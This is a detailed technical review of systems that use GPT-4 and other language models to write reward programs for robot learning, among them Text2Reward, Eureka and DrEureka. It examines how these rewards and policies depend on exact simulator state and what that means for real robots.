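Xie and colleagues tested the policy on a real Franka Panda arm with two tasks, Pick Cube and Stack Cube.

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general image-segmentation model from Meta, outlines each object in the camera image.
2. A depth camera supplies an incomplete point cloud for each outlined object.
3. Software estimates the object's pose from this partial cloud.
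4. The policy takes the estimated pose, the joint angles and the gripper's pose, and outputs a small change in the gripper's position.
5. A standard calculation, inverse kinematics, finds joint angles that produce this change.

SAM outlines objects but does not identify them, so a system that stacks cubes also needs a way to tell cube A from cube B. Xie and colleagues do not describe how their system does this.

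Language to Rewards used a similar pose estimate to set up its simulated scene. Text2Reward feeds the estimate straight into a neural network that has learned to move the gripper to the cube's estimated position. A wrong estimate sends the gripper to the wrong place, much as it does with a planner, but training can prepare a policy for such errors.

Xie and colleagues write that the transfer needed only minor calibration and some random noise, but they do not specify which variables received noise or how much. If the noise is on the cube's position, the simulator gives the policy a slightly wrong position while the reward program uses the true one. A movement that works only with a perfect estimate then earns less on average than a more tolerant one, such as opening the gripper fully before descending. Using the true position in the reward helps because, if the reward used the policy's wrong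 position, its reaching term would be highest when the gripper was beside the cube.

Adding noise in training has a drawback, however, and there are other ways to handle bad estimates. In *An Open-source Recipe for Building Simulated Robot Manipulation Benchmarks*, Gu, Chen and colleagues describe an earlier test with Pick Cube and a peg insertion task. Their policies learned from demonstrations instead of a reward, but also took object poses as inputs and so had the same problem on a real arm. They warn that estimates get worse when the lighting is poor or something blocks the camera's view, and that heavy variation in the training data tends to smooth out a policy's movements. This can ruin a precise task like peg insertion, which leaves only 3 millimetres of clearance in the simulated version.

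Their own solution was to estimate the object's pose only at the start and again when the gripper first grasped it. After that, they assumed that the object moved with the gripper and calculated its pose from the arm's joints. This works even when the fingers cover the cube, and it avoids the delay of processing an image at every step. But the calculated pose is wrong if the cube slips. Xie and colleagues do not mention how often their system updated its poses.

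Designers can also remove the object pose from the deployed policy's inputs, as the later Text2Touch system does. Genesis World's tutorial *Manipulation with two-stage training*, for a newer simulator, gives exact object poses only to a teacher policy and gives the student policy camera images.

Xie and colleagues report no success rate or number of attempts for the real arm, and no measurement of pose error. Their paper shows still images of successful runs, and Text2Reward's project page has videos. Their released code includes instructions for the simulated experiments but not for the real arm. The test therefore shows that policies trained with generated rewards can complete both tasks using estimated poses, but not how often they succeed.

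*ManiSkill2* includes a more informative test of a similar setup. Gu, Xiang and colleagues used a reward and a simulated depth camera to train a Pick Cube policy, which succeeded 91% of the time in simulation. On a real arm it succeeded in 60% of 50 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 45% and 74%. They suspect that differences between simulated and real depth images caused the drop. Their policy processed the point cloud without a separate pose estimate and used a different arm, so Text2Reward's success rate could have been higher or lower. Still, the result shows that a policy's success rate can fall by about a third between simulation and hardware, even when the object is a single cube.

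### Why a cube is an easy object

A cube resting on a table has a fixed height, so the software needs only two numbers for its location and one for its angle. The angle matters only within 90 degrees because a cube looks the same after a quarter turn. The handle of a mug, by contrast, can point in any direction and may be hidden behind the mug.

The cube's known size also helps with the incomplete point cloud. As with the apple, points from the front alone put the centre too close to the camera, but software can use the cube's width of 4 centimetres to correct for this. It cannot make the same correction for an unfamiliar object whose hidden side could have any shape.

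The gripper tolerates some of the remaining error because it opens to 8 centimetres, twice the cube's width. Even a cube turned by 45 degrees measures only 5.7 centimetres across and fits between the fingers. This helps because the policy on the real arm commanded only changes in position, so it could not turn the gripper.

Stacking requires more accurate position estimates. Cube A tips off cube B if their centres are more than 2 centimetres apart horizontally, which happens if the two estimates are each off by just over 1 centimetre in opposite directions. An error that shifts both estimates by the same amount in the same direction matters less, because the policy lines up one cube with the other.

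Policies that work from camera data do much worse with objects other than cubes. With point clouds from simulated cameras and the same amount of training, Gu, Xiang and colleagues' policies succeeded 94% of the time at Pick Cube and 95% at Stack Cube, but 51% at picking up varied household objects and 4% at turning faucets of different shapes. These objects are also harder to grip and move, so perception explains only part of the drop. Xie and colleagues tested their generated rewards for faucets, cabinets and chairs only in simulation.

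## Eureka: reward code written from the simulator's source code

In October 2023, a month after Text2Reward appeared, Ma and colleagues published Eureka. Both methods use GPT-4 to write a whole reward function in Python, then train a policy with it in simulation. Unlike Text2Reward, Eureka gives GPT-4 part of the simulator's source code, so nobody has to describe the environment for it. Eureka also tests many reward programs for each task and uses the results to prompt GPT-4 for better ones.

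### What GPT-4 receives

Most of the experiments use Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). *Isaac Gym*, the paper that introduced it, describes an interface that gives Python code "direct access to physics buffers", the memory where the physics engine stores its current values. Each environment is a Python class with a function, usually called `compute_observations`, that collects the values the policy receives. A script copies this function into the prompt, along with a short description of the task. For a simulated humanoid, the copied code includes the position, orientation and speed of the torso, the angle, speed and force of every joint, and the readings of several force sensors.

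The prompt to GPT-4 includes the rule that the reward's inputs "must contain only attributes of the provided environment class definition". This rule is meant to stop the model from inventing variables, a problem Xie and colleagues had found in some of their generated programs. The reward can still use values that a robot could not measure, because the class can have an exact value for anything in the simulation.

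Ma and colleagues give two reasons for copying only this part of the source code. The full code would be expensive to process and might not fit into the prompt. They also want a prompt that does "not leak simulation internals", so that it works with other simulators. Leaving out simulator-specific code does not help move a reward program to a robot, however, because the remaining variables still have exact values that only a simulator can supply.

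Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a humanoid task in a second simulator, MuJoCo, with almost the same prompt. Eureka's reward led to a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward, so the prompt worked in this simulator too. But the variable list for this task has 376 numbers, and 84 of them describe the external forces on the humanoid's body parts, which a real humanoid would need force sensors all over its body to measure.

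Since `compute_observations` builds the policy's inputs, the code given to GPT-4 mostly contains variables that the simulated policy also receives. The policies in these experiments therefore depend on exact state about as much as the rewards do, and the policies' dependence is the bigger obstacle to using them on a robot. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose* documents a similar task in another simulator, where the policy's 157 inputs include the position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity of the cube that the hand is turning. A real hand would need all 157 inputs at every step.

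### Sixteen programs in each of five rounds

The search for a good reward works as follows.

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs from the same prompt.
2. The learning algorithm trains a separate policy with each program that runs without errors.
3. The simulator computes the fitness function F, the task score supplied by people, for each policy.
4. Eureka adds the best program and a summary of its training run to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 new programs.

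After five rounds, Eureka returns the highest-scoring program from any round. Each search tries up to 80 programs, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task.

Writing 16 programs at once protects the search against faulty code. Even if each program had an independent 75% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about 1% of the time. In the experiments, at least one program in the first round always ran.

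This approach depends on fast simulation. *Isaac Gym* reports that a simulated hand learned to turn a cube in 35 minutes on a single GPU. At that speed, 80 training runs would take about 47 hours on one GPU, or 6 hours on eight. Ma and colleagues ran each search in less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs.

The summary in step 4 is called reward reflection. Each program has to return its individual terms along with the total reward, and Eureka records their values at regular intervals during training. The prompt to GPT-4 includes these values, the task score, and advice on how to interpret them. For example, if a term hardly changes during training, the learning algorithm cannot improve it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it.

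In one example, a humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reward's speed term rose from about 1 to 204 during training, while its posture term stayed close to 3.3. GPT-4 reduced the scale of both terms and added a penalty for using too much energy, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues removed the term values from the summary and left only the task score, Eureka's average result on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

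### A reward for turning an object in the hand

The paper's main example is a reward for a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. This is a condensed version of the program, after several changes by GPT-4:

```python
def compute_reward(object_rot, goal_rot, object_angvel,
                   object_pos, fingertip_pos):
    rot_diff = abs(sum(object_rot * goal_rot) - 1) / 2
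    rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)              # match the target

    nearest  = min(length(fingertip_pos - object_pos))
    distance = exp(-10 * nearest)               # keep a finger close

    spin     = length(object_angvel)            # radians per second
    penalty  = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0

    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
```

The program has five inputs, and a real hand would get them in different ways.

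| Variable | Meaning | On a real hand |
|---|---|---|
| `goal_rot` | Target orientation | Known, because people or software choose it |
| `fingertip_pos` | Position of each fingertip | Computed from the joint angles |
| `object_pos` | Position of the object | Estimated, usually from camera images |
| `object_rot` | Orientation of the object | Estimated, usually from camera images |
| `object_angvel` | How fast the object spins, and about which axis | Computed from successive orientation estimates, unless the object contains a gyroscope |

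The rotation term compares `object_rot` and `goal_rot`, which are quaternions, sets of four numbers that describe an orientation. The program multiplies them number by number and adds the products. If the two quaternions are equal, the sum is 1 and so is the rotation term. The term falls to 0.60 when the object is 30 degrees from the target, and to 0.01 at 90 degrees.

This line compares quaternions incorrectly, a mistake unrelated to sensors. Every orientation has two quaternions, one the negative of the other, and the program treats them as far apart. An object exactly on target can therefore get a rotation term of almost 0.

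The program measures the distance from each fingertip to the object's centre and uses the smallest. The real Shadow Hand has the sensors to locate its fingertips. According to Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand E Technical Specification* (2022), all sensing is built into the hand and forearm. The object's position has to come from an external camera, calibrated so that both positions use the same coordinates. Small errors do little harm. If the nearest fingertip is 3 centimetres from the centre and the estimate is 4 centimetres, the distance term is 0.67 instead of 0.74.

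The last term is meant to penalize fast spinning, but above 0.5 radians per second (29 degrees per second), the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. It is about 1 just above that speed, 0.08 at 1 radian per second, and nearly zero at 2. A policy can therefore avoid the penalty by turning the object either slowly or quickly.

In an example in the appendix, GPT-4 added a penalty of the same form, with a higher threshold, to a reward that had contained only the rotation term, and the task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Since Eureka tests each candidate with a single training run, the increase may be due to chance. The search still keeps whichever program scores best, so a term can remain in the reward even if it does not do what its name suggests.

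### How an object at rest appears to spin

The spin term is also the one that would suffer most from estimated values. Suppose that a camera system estimates the object's angle about one axis 30 times a second. The errors are random and independent, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is 1 degree. To get the spin, the software takes the difference between two successive angles and divides it by the time between them, a thirtieth of a second. Both angles contain an error, so the typical error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 1.41 degrees. In radians per second, the typical error of the spin is

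√2 × (π / 180) × 30 ≈ 0.74.

If the object is lying still, the estimated spin is entirely this error. With normally distributed errors, the estimated spin about one axis is above the threshold of 0.5 in about half of all frames. The program combines the spin about all three axes, and if each has the same error, a motionless object's estimated spin is above the threshold in about 93% of frames.

The same 1-degree error would only lower the rotation term from 1 to 0.9994 for an object on target, so a pose estimate can be accurate enough for one line of a reward program but useless for another.

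Engineers can reduce the problem by comparing images that are further apart in time. With a gap of ten frames, the typical error falls to 0.07 radians per second, and a motionless object almost never crosses the threshold. But the estimate is then the average spin over the last third of a second, which is a long time for a hand that is about to drop something. A constant error, such as one from a camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle, largely cancels out when the software subtracts one estimate from the next.

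None of this affected Eureka's training, because the simulator supplied the exact spin. Even on hardware, it would affect this reward only slightly, because the spin term subtracts at most 0.2. The calculation matters more for a policy that takes the object's spin as an input.

### The fitness function also uses exact state

Eureka also uses exact state to score the trained policies. For the hand task, the fitness function counts how many times in a row the object comes within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of its target. For a cabinet task, it checks whether the door is open beyond a certain point. The people who built the benchmarks wrote these functions, and GPT-4 receives only the resulting scores.

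Such a score can measure something quite different from the task itself. In a task called Kettle, two simulated hands have to pick up a kettle and a bucket and pour water from the kettle into the bucket. The task description mentions many small balls that stand in for the water. But the fitness function counts a trial as a success if the kettle's spout is less than 5 centimetres from the bucket, without checking whether the kettle is tilted or whether any balls end up in the bucket.

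Ma and colleagues used the Kettle task to test whether Eureka could improve a human-written reward. The original reward led to a success rate of 11%, and one round of changes by GPT-4 raised it to 91%. GPT-4 gave more weight to the distance between the spout and the bucket, relative to the distances between the fingers and the handles. Neither reward program has a term for the water or the kettle's angle. In 91% of attempts, therefore, the hands brought the spout to the bucket, which is difficult to coordinate, but they may not have poured anything.

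On a real robot, it would be easier to measure the right thing, which is how much water reaches the bucket. A kitchen scale under the bucket would be enough, whereas finding the spout would require the kettle's full pose and a model of its shape. In the simulator, reading the positions of the spout and bucket is easier than counting the balls that represent water.

Several later papers criticise Eureka for needing a score at all. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a "serious limitation", because Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance by itself. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) objects that Eureka "assumes access to the ground-truth reward signal".

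Sapora and colleagues replace the score with expert demonstrations. Their system searches for a reward program that gives high values to states from the demonstrations and low values to other states. When GPT-4o wrote the code, policies trained with these programs on four simulated MuJoCo robots achieved between 77% and 97% of the performance of policies trained with the true reward. The method needs no fitness function, but the reward program still takes the state as its input. To use the method with demonstrations on a real robot, researchers would have to estimate that state or write the reward in terms of sensor data.

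### Replacing the score with comments from people

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want, and that many tasks have none. For such cases, they propose that a person watch the policy and describe what is wrong in ordinary words, much as in Text2Reward. GPT-4 then writes only one program per round, and the person's comment replaces the training statistics.

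Ma and colleagues had a person comment on the running humanoid's gait so that GPT-4 could revise the reward. The first policy moved forward in a series of squat jumps. After the person commented on this, the humanoid alternated its legs but kept its body very low, like a duck. The next version hopped on one foot. When GPT-4 corrected the hopping, it removed the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask it to restore the penalty. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students videos, in random order, of this humanoid and one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the person's comments, although it ran slightly slower.

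This is good evidence that a person can guide the search without a fitness function. But the reward still uses exact state, and a person watching a video cannot tell whether the program uses the right variables. One line in the humanoid's reward, meant to penalise jumping with both feet off the ground, reads entries 54 and 55 of the observations. According to the observation code in the paper's appendix, these entries contain the forces at the first two joints, and the force sensor readings begin at entry 75. The line subtracts points when the entries are exactly zero, so it probably had almost no effect.

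Later systems watch the policy automatically. In *RDA* (2026), a model that can process images examines the policy's behavior, diagnoses failures, and checks which parts of the task the policy completed. The paper contrasts this with Eureka, which receives only numerical statistics about each reward term.

### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 different robots. Nine tasks came with Isaac Gym and included walking, flying and opening a cabinet. The other 20 used a pair of Shadow Hands for tasks such as throwing and catching objects, opening bottles and stacking blocks. The researchers who designed the tasks had also written a reward for each.

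According to the paper's abstract, Eureka beat these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat them on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

Eureka had an advantage in the comparison because it chose its rewards from dozens of candidates using the same fitness function later used in the comparison, while the experts had one reward per task. The experts also had an advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards and Eureka had to use those settings unchanged. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies with every final reward so that a single lucky training run could not decide the result.

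The Eureka paper also compares Eureka with Language to Rewards, adapted to train policies. The fixed reward functions for Language to Rewards were built from parts of the expert rewards where possible, which gave it an advantage. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on tasks with hands, such as Kettle, where it succeeded 7% of the time. Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both systems had tried the same number of programs, so its freedom to write any formula seems to have mattered as well as its search.

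The best-known result is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen between its fingers. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward from Eureka. It then practised with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin, after which it could spin the pen many times in a row. Policies trained on only one of these two stages did not complete a single spin.

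In pen spinning, the simulator also uses exact state to determine when to change targets. The policy receives a target orientation as input, and the simulator switches to the next target once the pen is close enough to the current one. On a real hand, the switch would have to rely on an estimated pose. If the estimate were too far off, the target might change too early or never. A pen's pose is difficult to estimate because the pen is thin, moves quickly and is often partly hidden by a finger.

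Ma and colleagues did not test any of these policies on a real robot. Policies from later related systems, including Text2Touch and DrEureka, were tested on real robots. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes DrEureka as an extension of Eureka that automates domain randomisation, or training across many randomly varied simulator settings.

### Choosing which variables a reward uses

Ma and colleagues suggest, based on tests with human-written rewards such as the one for Kettle, that people are usually better at identifying the relevant state variables than at turning them into a reward. Eureka leaves both steps to GPT-4, and the prompt contains only the most recent best program. If a variable proved useful two rounds earlier and then dropped out, GPT-4 has no record of that.

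*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a table that records, across the whole search, how many reward programs have used each state variable and how much that variable has contributed to success. Each program's success rate is split equally among the variables it uses. If a program uses four variables and its policy succeeds 80% of the time, each variable gets 0.2. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to try variables that have contributed a lot but appeared in few programs.

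In odd-numbered rounds, GPT-4 looks for a different set of variables. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps the variables and changes the formulas, unless the success rate is still too low.

Dividing the credit equally gives a useless variable as much credit as a useful one in the same program. Over many programs, a useless variable should also appear in unsuccessful ones and end up with less credit, but 80 programs may be too few for this when an environment has dozens of variables.

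Heng and colleagues also found that task descriptions and fitness functions can contradict each other, and they have a second language model reconcile them before the search begins. For example, the description of DoorCloseInward, a two-handed task in Eureka's appendix, asks for a closed door to be opened, but its fitness function rewards a small distance between the door handles. The corresponding task for opening the door rewards a large distance. GPT-4 was therefore writing rewards for opening the door, while the search selected rewards for closing it.

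On the 20 two-handed tasks, the new method did better than Eureka on nine, equally well on five and worse on six. This difference could easily be chance, so the method's advantage is unproven. Heng and colleagues attribute the losses to success thresholds that were too high, which made GPT-4 spend too many rounds choosing variables. When they reran two of the six lost tasks with a lower threshold, the method did better than Eureka on both.

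The table ranks variables only by how much they contribute to success in simulation, so it treats a joint angle and a contact force the same way. For a reward that has to run on a robot, the table would also need to show how accurately the robot can measure each variable. Heng and colleagues leave real-world use to future work.

### Programs that also choose the policy's inputs

Eureka changes the reward but keeps the policy's inputs fixed. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, a system in which a language model writes code for both. One program computes the reward from the simulator's raw state. A second, called the observation program, computes up to 512 numbers from the same state. The policy receives these numbers, rather than sensor readings, as its inputs.

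A search runs for 30 rounds. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changes an earlier pair of programs, and LIMEN trains new policies with the result and measures their success rate. LIMEN keeps the good pairs, sorted by the number of policy inputs and the complexity of the reward code, so that the search doesn't keep refining a single design.

Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on five simulated tasks. In three, an agent on a grid has to find, move or combine objects. In the other two, a four-legged robot has to stay in place while something pushes it, and a robot arm has to follow a moving point. The researchers compared the full system with a version that changed only the reward, as Eureka and Text2Reward do.

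On the two harder grid tasks, the reward-only version reached success rates of 19% and 1%, while the full system reached 99% and 85%. The policy's standard input in these tasks is a view of the 7 by 7 squares around the agent. Jaswal and colleagues attribute the reward-only version's low success rates to the format of this input, which does not state how objects relate to each other. But an observation program can use the state of the whole grid, so some of the improvement may come from information the agent did not have before, which no reward could have supplied.

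With the robot arm, however, the reward-only version succeeded 70% of the time and the full system only 45%. The raw state already contained what the policy needed, and Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the generated inputs were unnecessarily complicated.

The pair of programs that scored 45% had scored 67% during the search, based on three training runs. Jaswal and colleagues got the lower figure when they trained ten new policies with the same pair. The highest of 30 noisy scores is usually too high, because luck helps to put it at the top. Eureka's search scores have the same problem, and each comes from a single training run.

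On a real robot, the observation program would have to keep running after training. LIMEN's programs often compute distances and directions between objects, which a robot could obtain only by estimating where the objects are. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on privileged state and suggest reducing this reliance in future work. One way would be to let the reward program keep using everything in the simulator but limit the observation program to what the robot's sensors can measure.

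## DrEureka: transfer to a walking robot and a robot hand

Eureka produced rewards only for simulated robots. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, extended it to real ones. GPT-4 wrote a reward and then chose the settings for domain randomisation, which helps a policy tolerate differences between the simulator and the real world. The researchers tested the policies on a four-legged robot and a robot hand. None of these policies used a camera, although their rewards used values such as the position of a cube or a ball.

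DrEureka has three stages.

1. GPT-4 searches for a reward as in Eureka, but with safety instructions in the prompt. This produces a reward program and a first policy.
2. Software runs the first policy in altered simulators and finds, for each physical setting, the range in which the policy still works.
3. GPT-4 chooses which settings to vary during training, and how widely, within those ranges. The learning algorithm then trains new policies with the same reward.

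### Safety instructions in the prompt

Eureka's search keeps whichever reward leads to the highest score in the simulator. A simulated robot can often raise its score by driving its motors too hard or moving unnaturally, and it does not wear out or break. Penalizing large torques usually makes the robot somewhat slower, so a search based only on the score tends to drop rewards with such a penalty.

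Ma and colleagues tested a reward that GPT-4 wrote without safety instructions. It had terms for forward speed, smooth motor commands and low rotation of the body. The simulated robot ran at 1.83 metres per second, but with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. When GPT-4 was given safety instructions, still without domain randomisation, the resulting policy was slightly slower in simulation (1.70 metres per second) but reached 1.21 metres per second on the real robot.

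The safety instructions for walking ask for a steady torso about 0.34 metres above the ground, an upright posture, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits. Someone who knew how this robot should walk had to write them, so part of the human work moved from the reward code to the prompt.

An engineer could also add safety terms to a finished reward, but if their weights are too large, the robot may hardly move. GPT-4 instead writes all the terms together and can balance them. This is a condensed version of its program for walking:

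```python
def compute_reward():
    speed  = exp(-abs(torso_velocity_x - 2.0))          # metres per second
    height = exp(-5 * abs(torso_height - 0.34))         # metres
    tilt   = exp(-5 * length(gravity_direction - [0, 0, -1]))
    limits = 0 if any_joint_beyond_its_limit else 1
    smooth = exp(-0.1 * length(action - last_action))

    return speed * height * tilt * limits * smooth
```

The program multiplies its terms, whereas the human-written reward for the same task adds them, which lets a robot make up for bad posture by running faster. Under the program, a robot that runs at exactly the right speed but leans by 10 degrees loses more than half its reward, and one that bends a joint past its limit gets nothing.

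### Finding a range for each physical setting

Even a safe reward trains a policy for one simulated world, whose friction, masses and motor strength will differ from the real ones. Domain randomisation needs a range for each of these. Ranges that are too narrow may not include the real values, and ranges that are too wide may prevent the policy from learning the task at all.

In the second stage, the software changes one setting at a time, leaves the others at their defaults, and runs the first policy. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still meets a success criterion become the limits for that setting. This takes little compute because it involves no training. But it doesn't test combinations, so a robot that can handle a heavy load or a slippery floor separately may still fall when it faces both.

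In the third stage, GPT-4 receives these limits and chooses narrower ranges. The table compares one of its choices for the walking robot with the ranges people chose in an earlier project, *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Margolis, Yang and colleagues, 2022).

| Setting | Values tested | First policy worked | GPT-4's choice | Margolis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.05 to 4 |
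| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | not listed |

GPT-4's output includes a comment explaining each choice. For example, the comment on gravity describes the changes as a substitute for minor slopes. A sideways pull of 0.2 metres per second squared corresponds to a slope of about 1.2 degrees.

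The second stage helped most with settings whose units give little idea of a sensible range. For the centre of mass, the test reduced the range from an absurd 10 metres away from the robot to 10 centimetres. It did not help with friction. The first policy passed the test even at a friction setting of 0, where a real robot could not push itself forward, perhaps because the simulator combines this value with the friction of the other surface.

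People still supplied some facts about the real world. The prompt for the robot hand includes the cube's measured mass, 0.046 kilograms, and GPT-4 chose a range of 0.04 to 0.05 kilograms for it.

### Walking: the policy lacks two values that the reward uses

The walking robot is a Unitree Go1, a small commercial robot with 12 joints. Its policy receives:

- the angle and speed of each joint,
- the direction of gravity relative to the body,
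- a history of past observations and actions.

The reward program uses the torso's forward speed and height, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and their fixed limits, and the current and previous actions. The policy's inputs do not include the torso's speed or height.

The robot can estimate both fairly well from its own measurements. While a foot stands firmly on flat ground, the torso moves forward as fast as the foot moves backward relative to it, and the torso's height is its vertical distance from the foot. The joint angles, joint speeds and direction of gravity are enough to calculate both. The calculation fails when the foot slips. *DribbleBot* (Ji, Margolis and Agrawal, 2023) trained a small network to predict the same robot's body speed from a history of its inputs, which in that case also included the position of a ball.

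A policy can also use its history to infer physical settings that no sensor measures. DrEureka uses a training method from Margolis and colleagues, in which a teacher policy with privileged state supervises the policy that will run on the robot. In their version, the history covers 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, and contains indirect evidence of the friction and the robot's load. Without a way to infer these settings, they explain, domain randomisation tends to produce cautious behaviour, because the policy must find one way of running that works on both ice and grass.

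### The hand and the yoga ball: the policy lacks the object

In the second task, a LEAP hand has to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. The hand has 16 joints and costs about 2,000 dollars to build (Shaw, Agarwal and Pathak, 2023, *LEAP Hand*). The policy receives only the 16 joint angles and has a memory of earlier ones. The reward program uses the joint angles and also the cube's position, velocity and angular velocity, which the policy does not receive.

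This is a larger gap than in walking, but turning a cube about a vertical axis does not require knowing its orientation, because the fingers can repeat the same movements after every quarter turn. The joint angles also give some information about the cube, since a finger that presses against it stops short of the angle the policy commanded. Shaw and colleagues, who designed the hand and the task, call this blind rotation.

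In the third task, the Go1 has to balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball 86 centimetres across. The policy has the same inputs as for walking, plus the direction the robot faces. It does not receive the ball's position, and the researchers confirm on the project page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer*, that all their policies run only on proprioception. But the reward program does use the ball's position, along with the height of the torso, the positions of the feet, and the current and previous actions.

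| Task | Used by the reward but missing from the policy's inputs |
|---|---|
| Walking | Torso speed, torso height |
| Turning a cube | Cube position, velocity and angular velocity |
| Walking on a ball | Ball position, torso height, position of the feet in the room |

The robot can calculate from its joint angles where its feet are relative to its torso, but not where they are in the room. This also gives it a good estimate of where the ball is, because its feet are on the ball. Three points on a sphere of known size are enough to locate its centre, so three feet on the ball would give the ball's position if it were perfectly rigid. The robot could not use its joint angles to locate a ball it was not touching.

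This program mostly rewards the robot for staying up, and the exact position hardly affects the reward. One term is about 1.5 while the torso is higher than the top of the ball, and 0 otherwise. Another falls only from 1.92 to 1.81 when the distance between the feet and the top of the ball grows from 20 to 50 centimetres.

### Results for walking

In the main test, the Go1 had to run along a 5-metre laboratory track at 2 metres per second. Ma and colleagues compared DrEureka with the reward and physical settings from the earlier project by Margolis and colleagues. They also tested both on artificial grass, on a pavement outdoors, and with socks on the robot's feet. They report that, across these conditions, the policies trained with DrEureka were 34% faster and went 20% further than those trained with the earlier reward and settings.

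The human-designed configuration was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It trained a policy to follow many different speeds, while DrEureka trained one for exactly 2 metres per second. Margolis and colleagues had also developed it for a different robot, the MIT Mini Cheetah, which reached 3.9 metres per second with it. The length of the track also limited the distance results, because the best DrEureka policy reached the end in every run. Ma and colleagues put little weight on the ranking and present the comparison as a check on whether DrEureka is useful.

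GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of physical settings, and the researchers trained policies with each set and tested them on the real robot. They could not pick the best policy in simulation because each one is trained and scored under its own settings. A policy that encounters only normal friction will usually score higher than one that also has to cross slippery floors, even if the second would do better in the real world. Testing every policy under the same simulated conditions would make the scores comparable, but somebody would have to choose those conditions, which is close to the problem DrEureka is supposed to solve.

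The average of the 16 is a fairer measure than the best, since choosing the best uses results from the real robot. On the laboratory track, the average speed was 1.66 metres per second and the best was 1.83, which are 26% and 39% faster than the human-designed configuration. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no way to choose a policy before real tests.

They also replaced parts of the system one at a time:

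| Reward | Physical settings varied in training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | The full ranges from stage 2 | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choices within those ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices, without the ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
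| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices within the ranges (average) | 1.66 | 4.64 |

The first two rows suggest that the new reward alone added little speed to the human-designed configuration. Most of the gain came with GPT-4's physical settings, although results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.44 in the human-designed configuration's speed. The reward still had to be safe, as the fall at the starting line shows.

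GPT-4 also needed the ranges from stage 2. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that they often triggered the motors' protective shutdown, and the researchers scored these policies as 0. The failures suggest that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the human-designed ranges, which were available online. They are not evidence about the reward code, which GPT-4 wrote before this stage.

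Two older methods, the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation, choose new settings after each round of tests on the real robot. With the same ranges from stage 2, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 metres per second and took 10 hours, while Bayesian optimisation reached 1.28 and took 20 hours. DrEureka, which can train all its policies in parallel, took 3 hours.

### Results for the hand and the ball

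DrEureka's best policy for the hand turned the cube by 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, or about one and a half turns. This was 2.9 times the human-designed policy's 3.24 radians, or 190% more, although Ma and colleagues describe it in their introduction as "nearly 300% more". On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube by 4.67 radians, 44% more than the human-designed policy. But they dropped it after 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

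The two rewards also encourage different behaviour. The human-written reward stops increasing at 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds, and it penalises torque and mechanical work. GPT-4's program has neither penalty, and its rotation term keeps rising, from 0.25 at that speed to 0.47 at twice the speed. The human-designed policy turned the cube at only 0.16 radians per second, so the cap cannot fully explain why it was slower. But a designer who wanted fast rotation would probably have written a different reward.

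In the laboratory, the robot stayed up on the yoga ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, while a person held it on a horizontal strap that kept it in the area without lifting it. The average in simulation was only 10.7 seconds, because the simulated robot faced random pushes and a wide range of physical settings. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, the robot once stayed up for more than four minutes, and it also coped with kicks to the ball and with a ball that was losing air. The simulator treats the ball as rigid, so the policy had never encountered a soft one. The project page also includes videos of falls. The experiment shows that the method can work on a new task, but it included no human-designed configuration, so it doesn't show that the method works better than an engineer would.

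### Varying the physics does not prepare a policy for bad measurements

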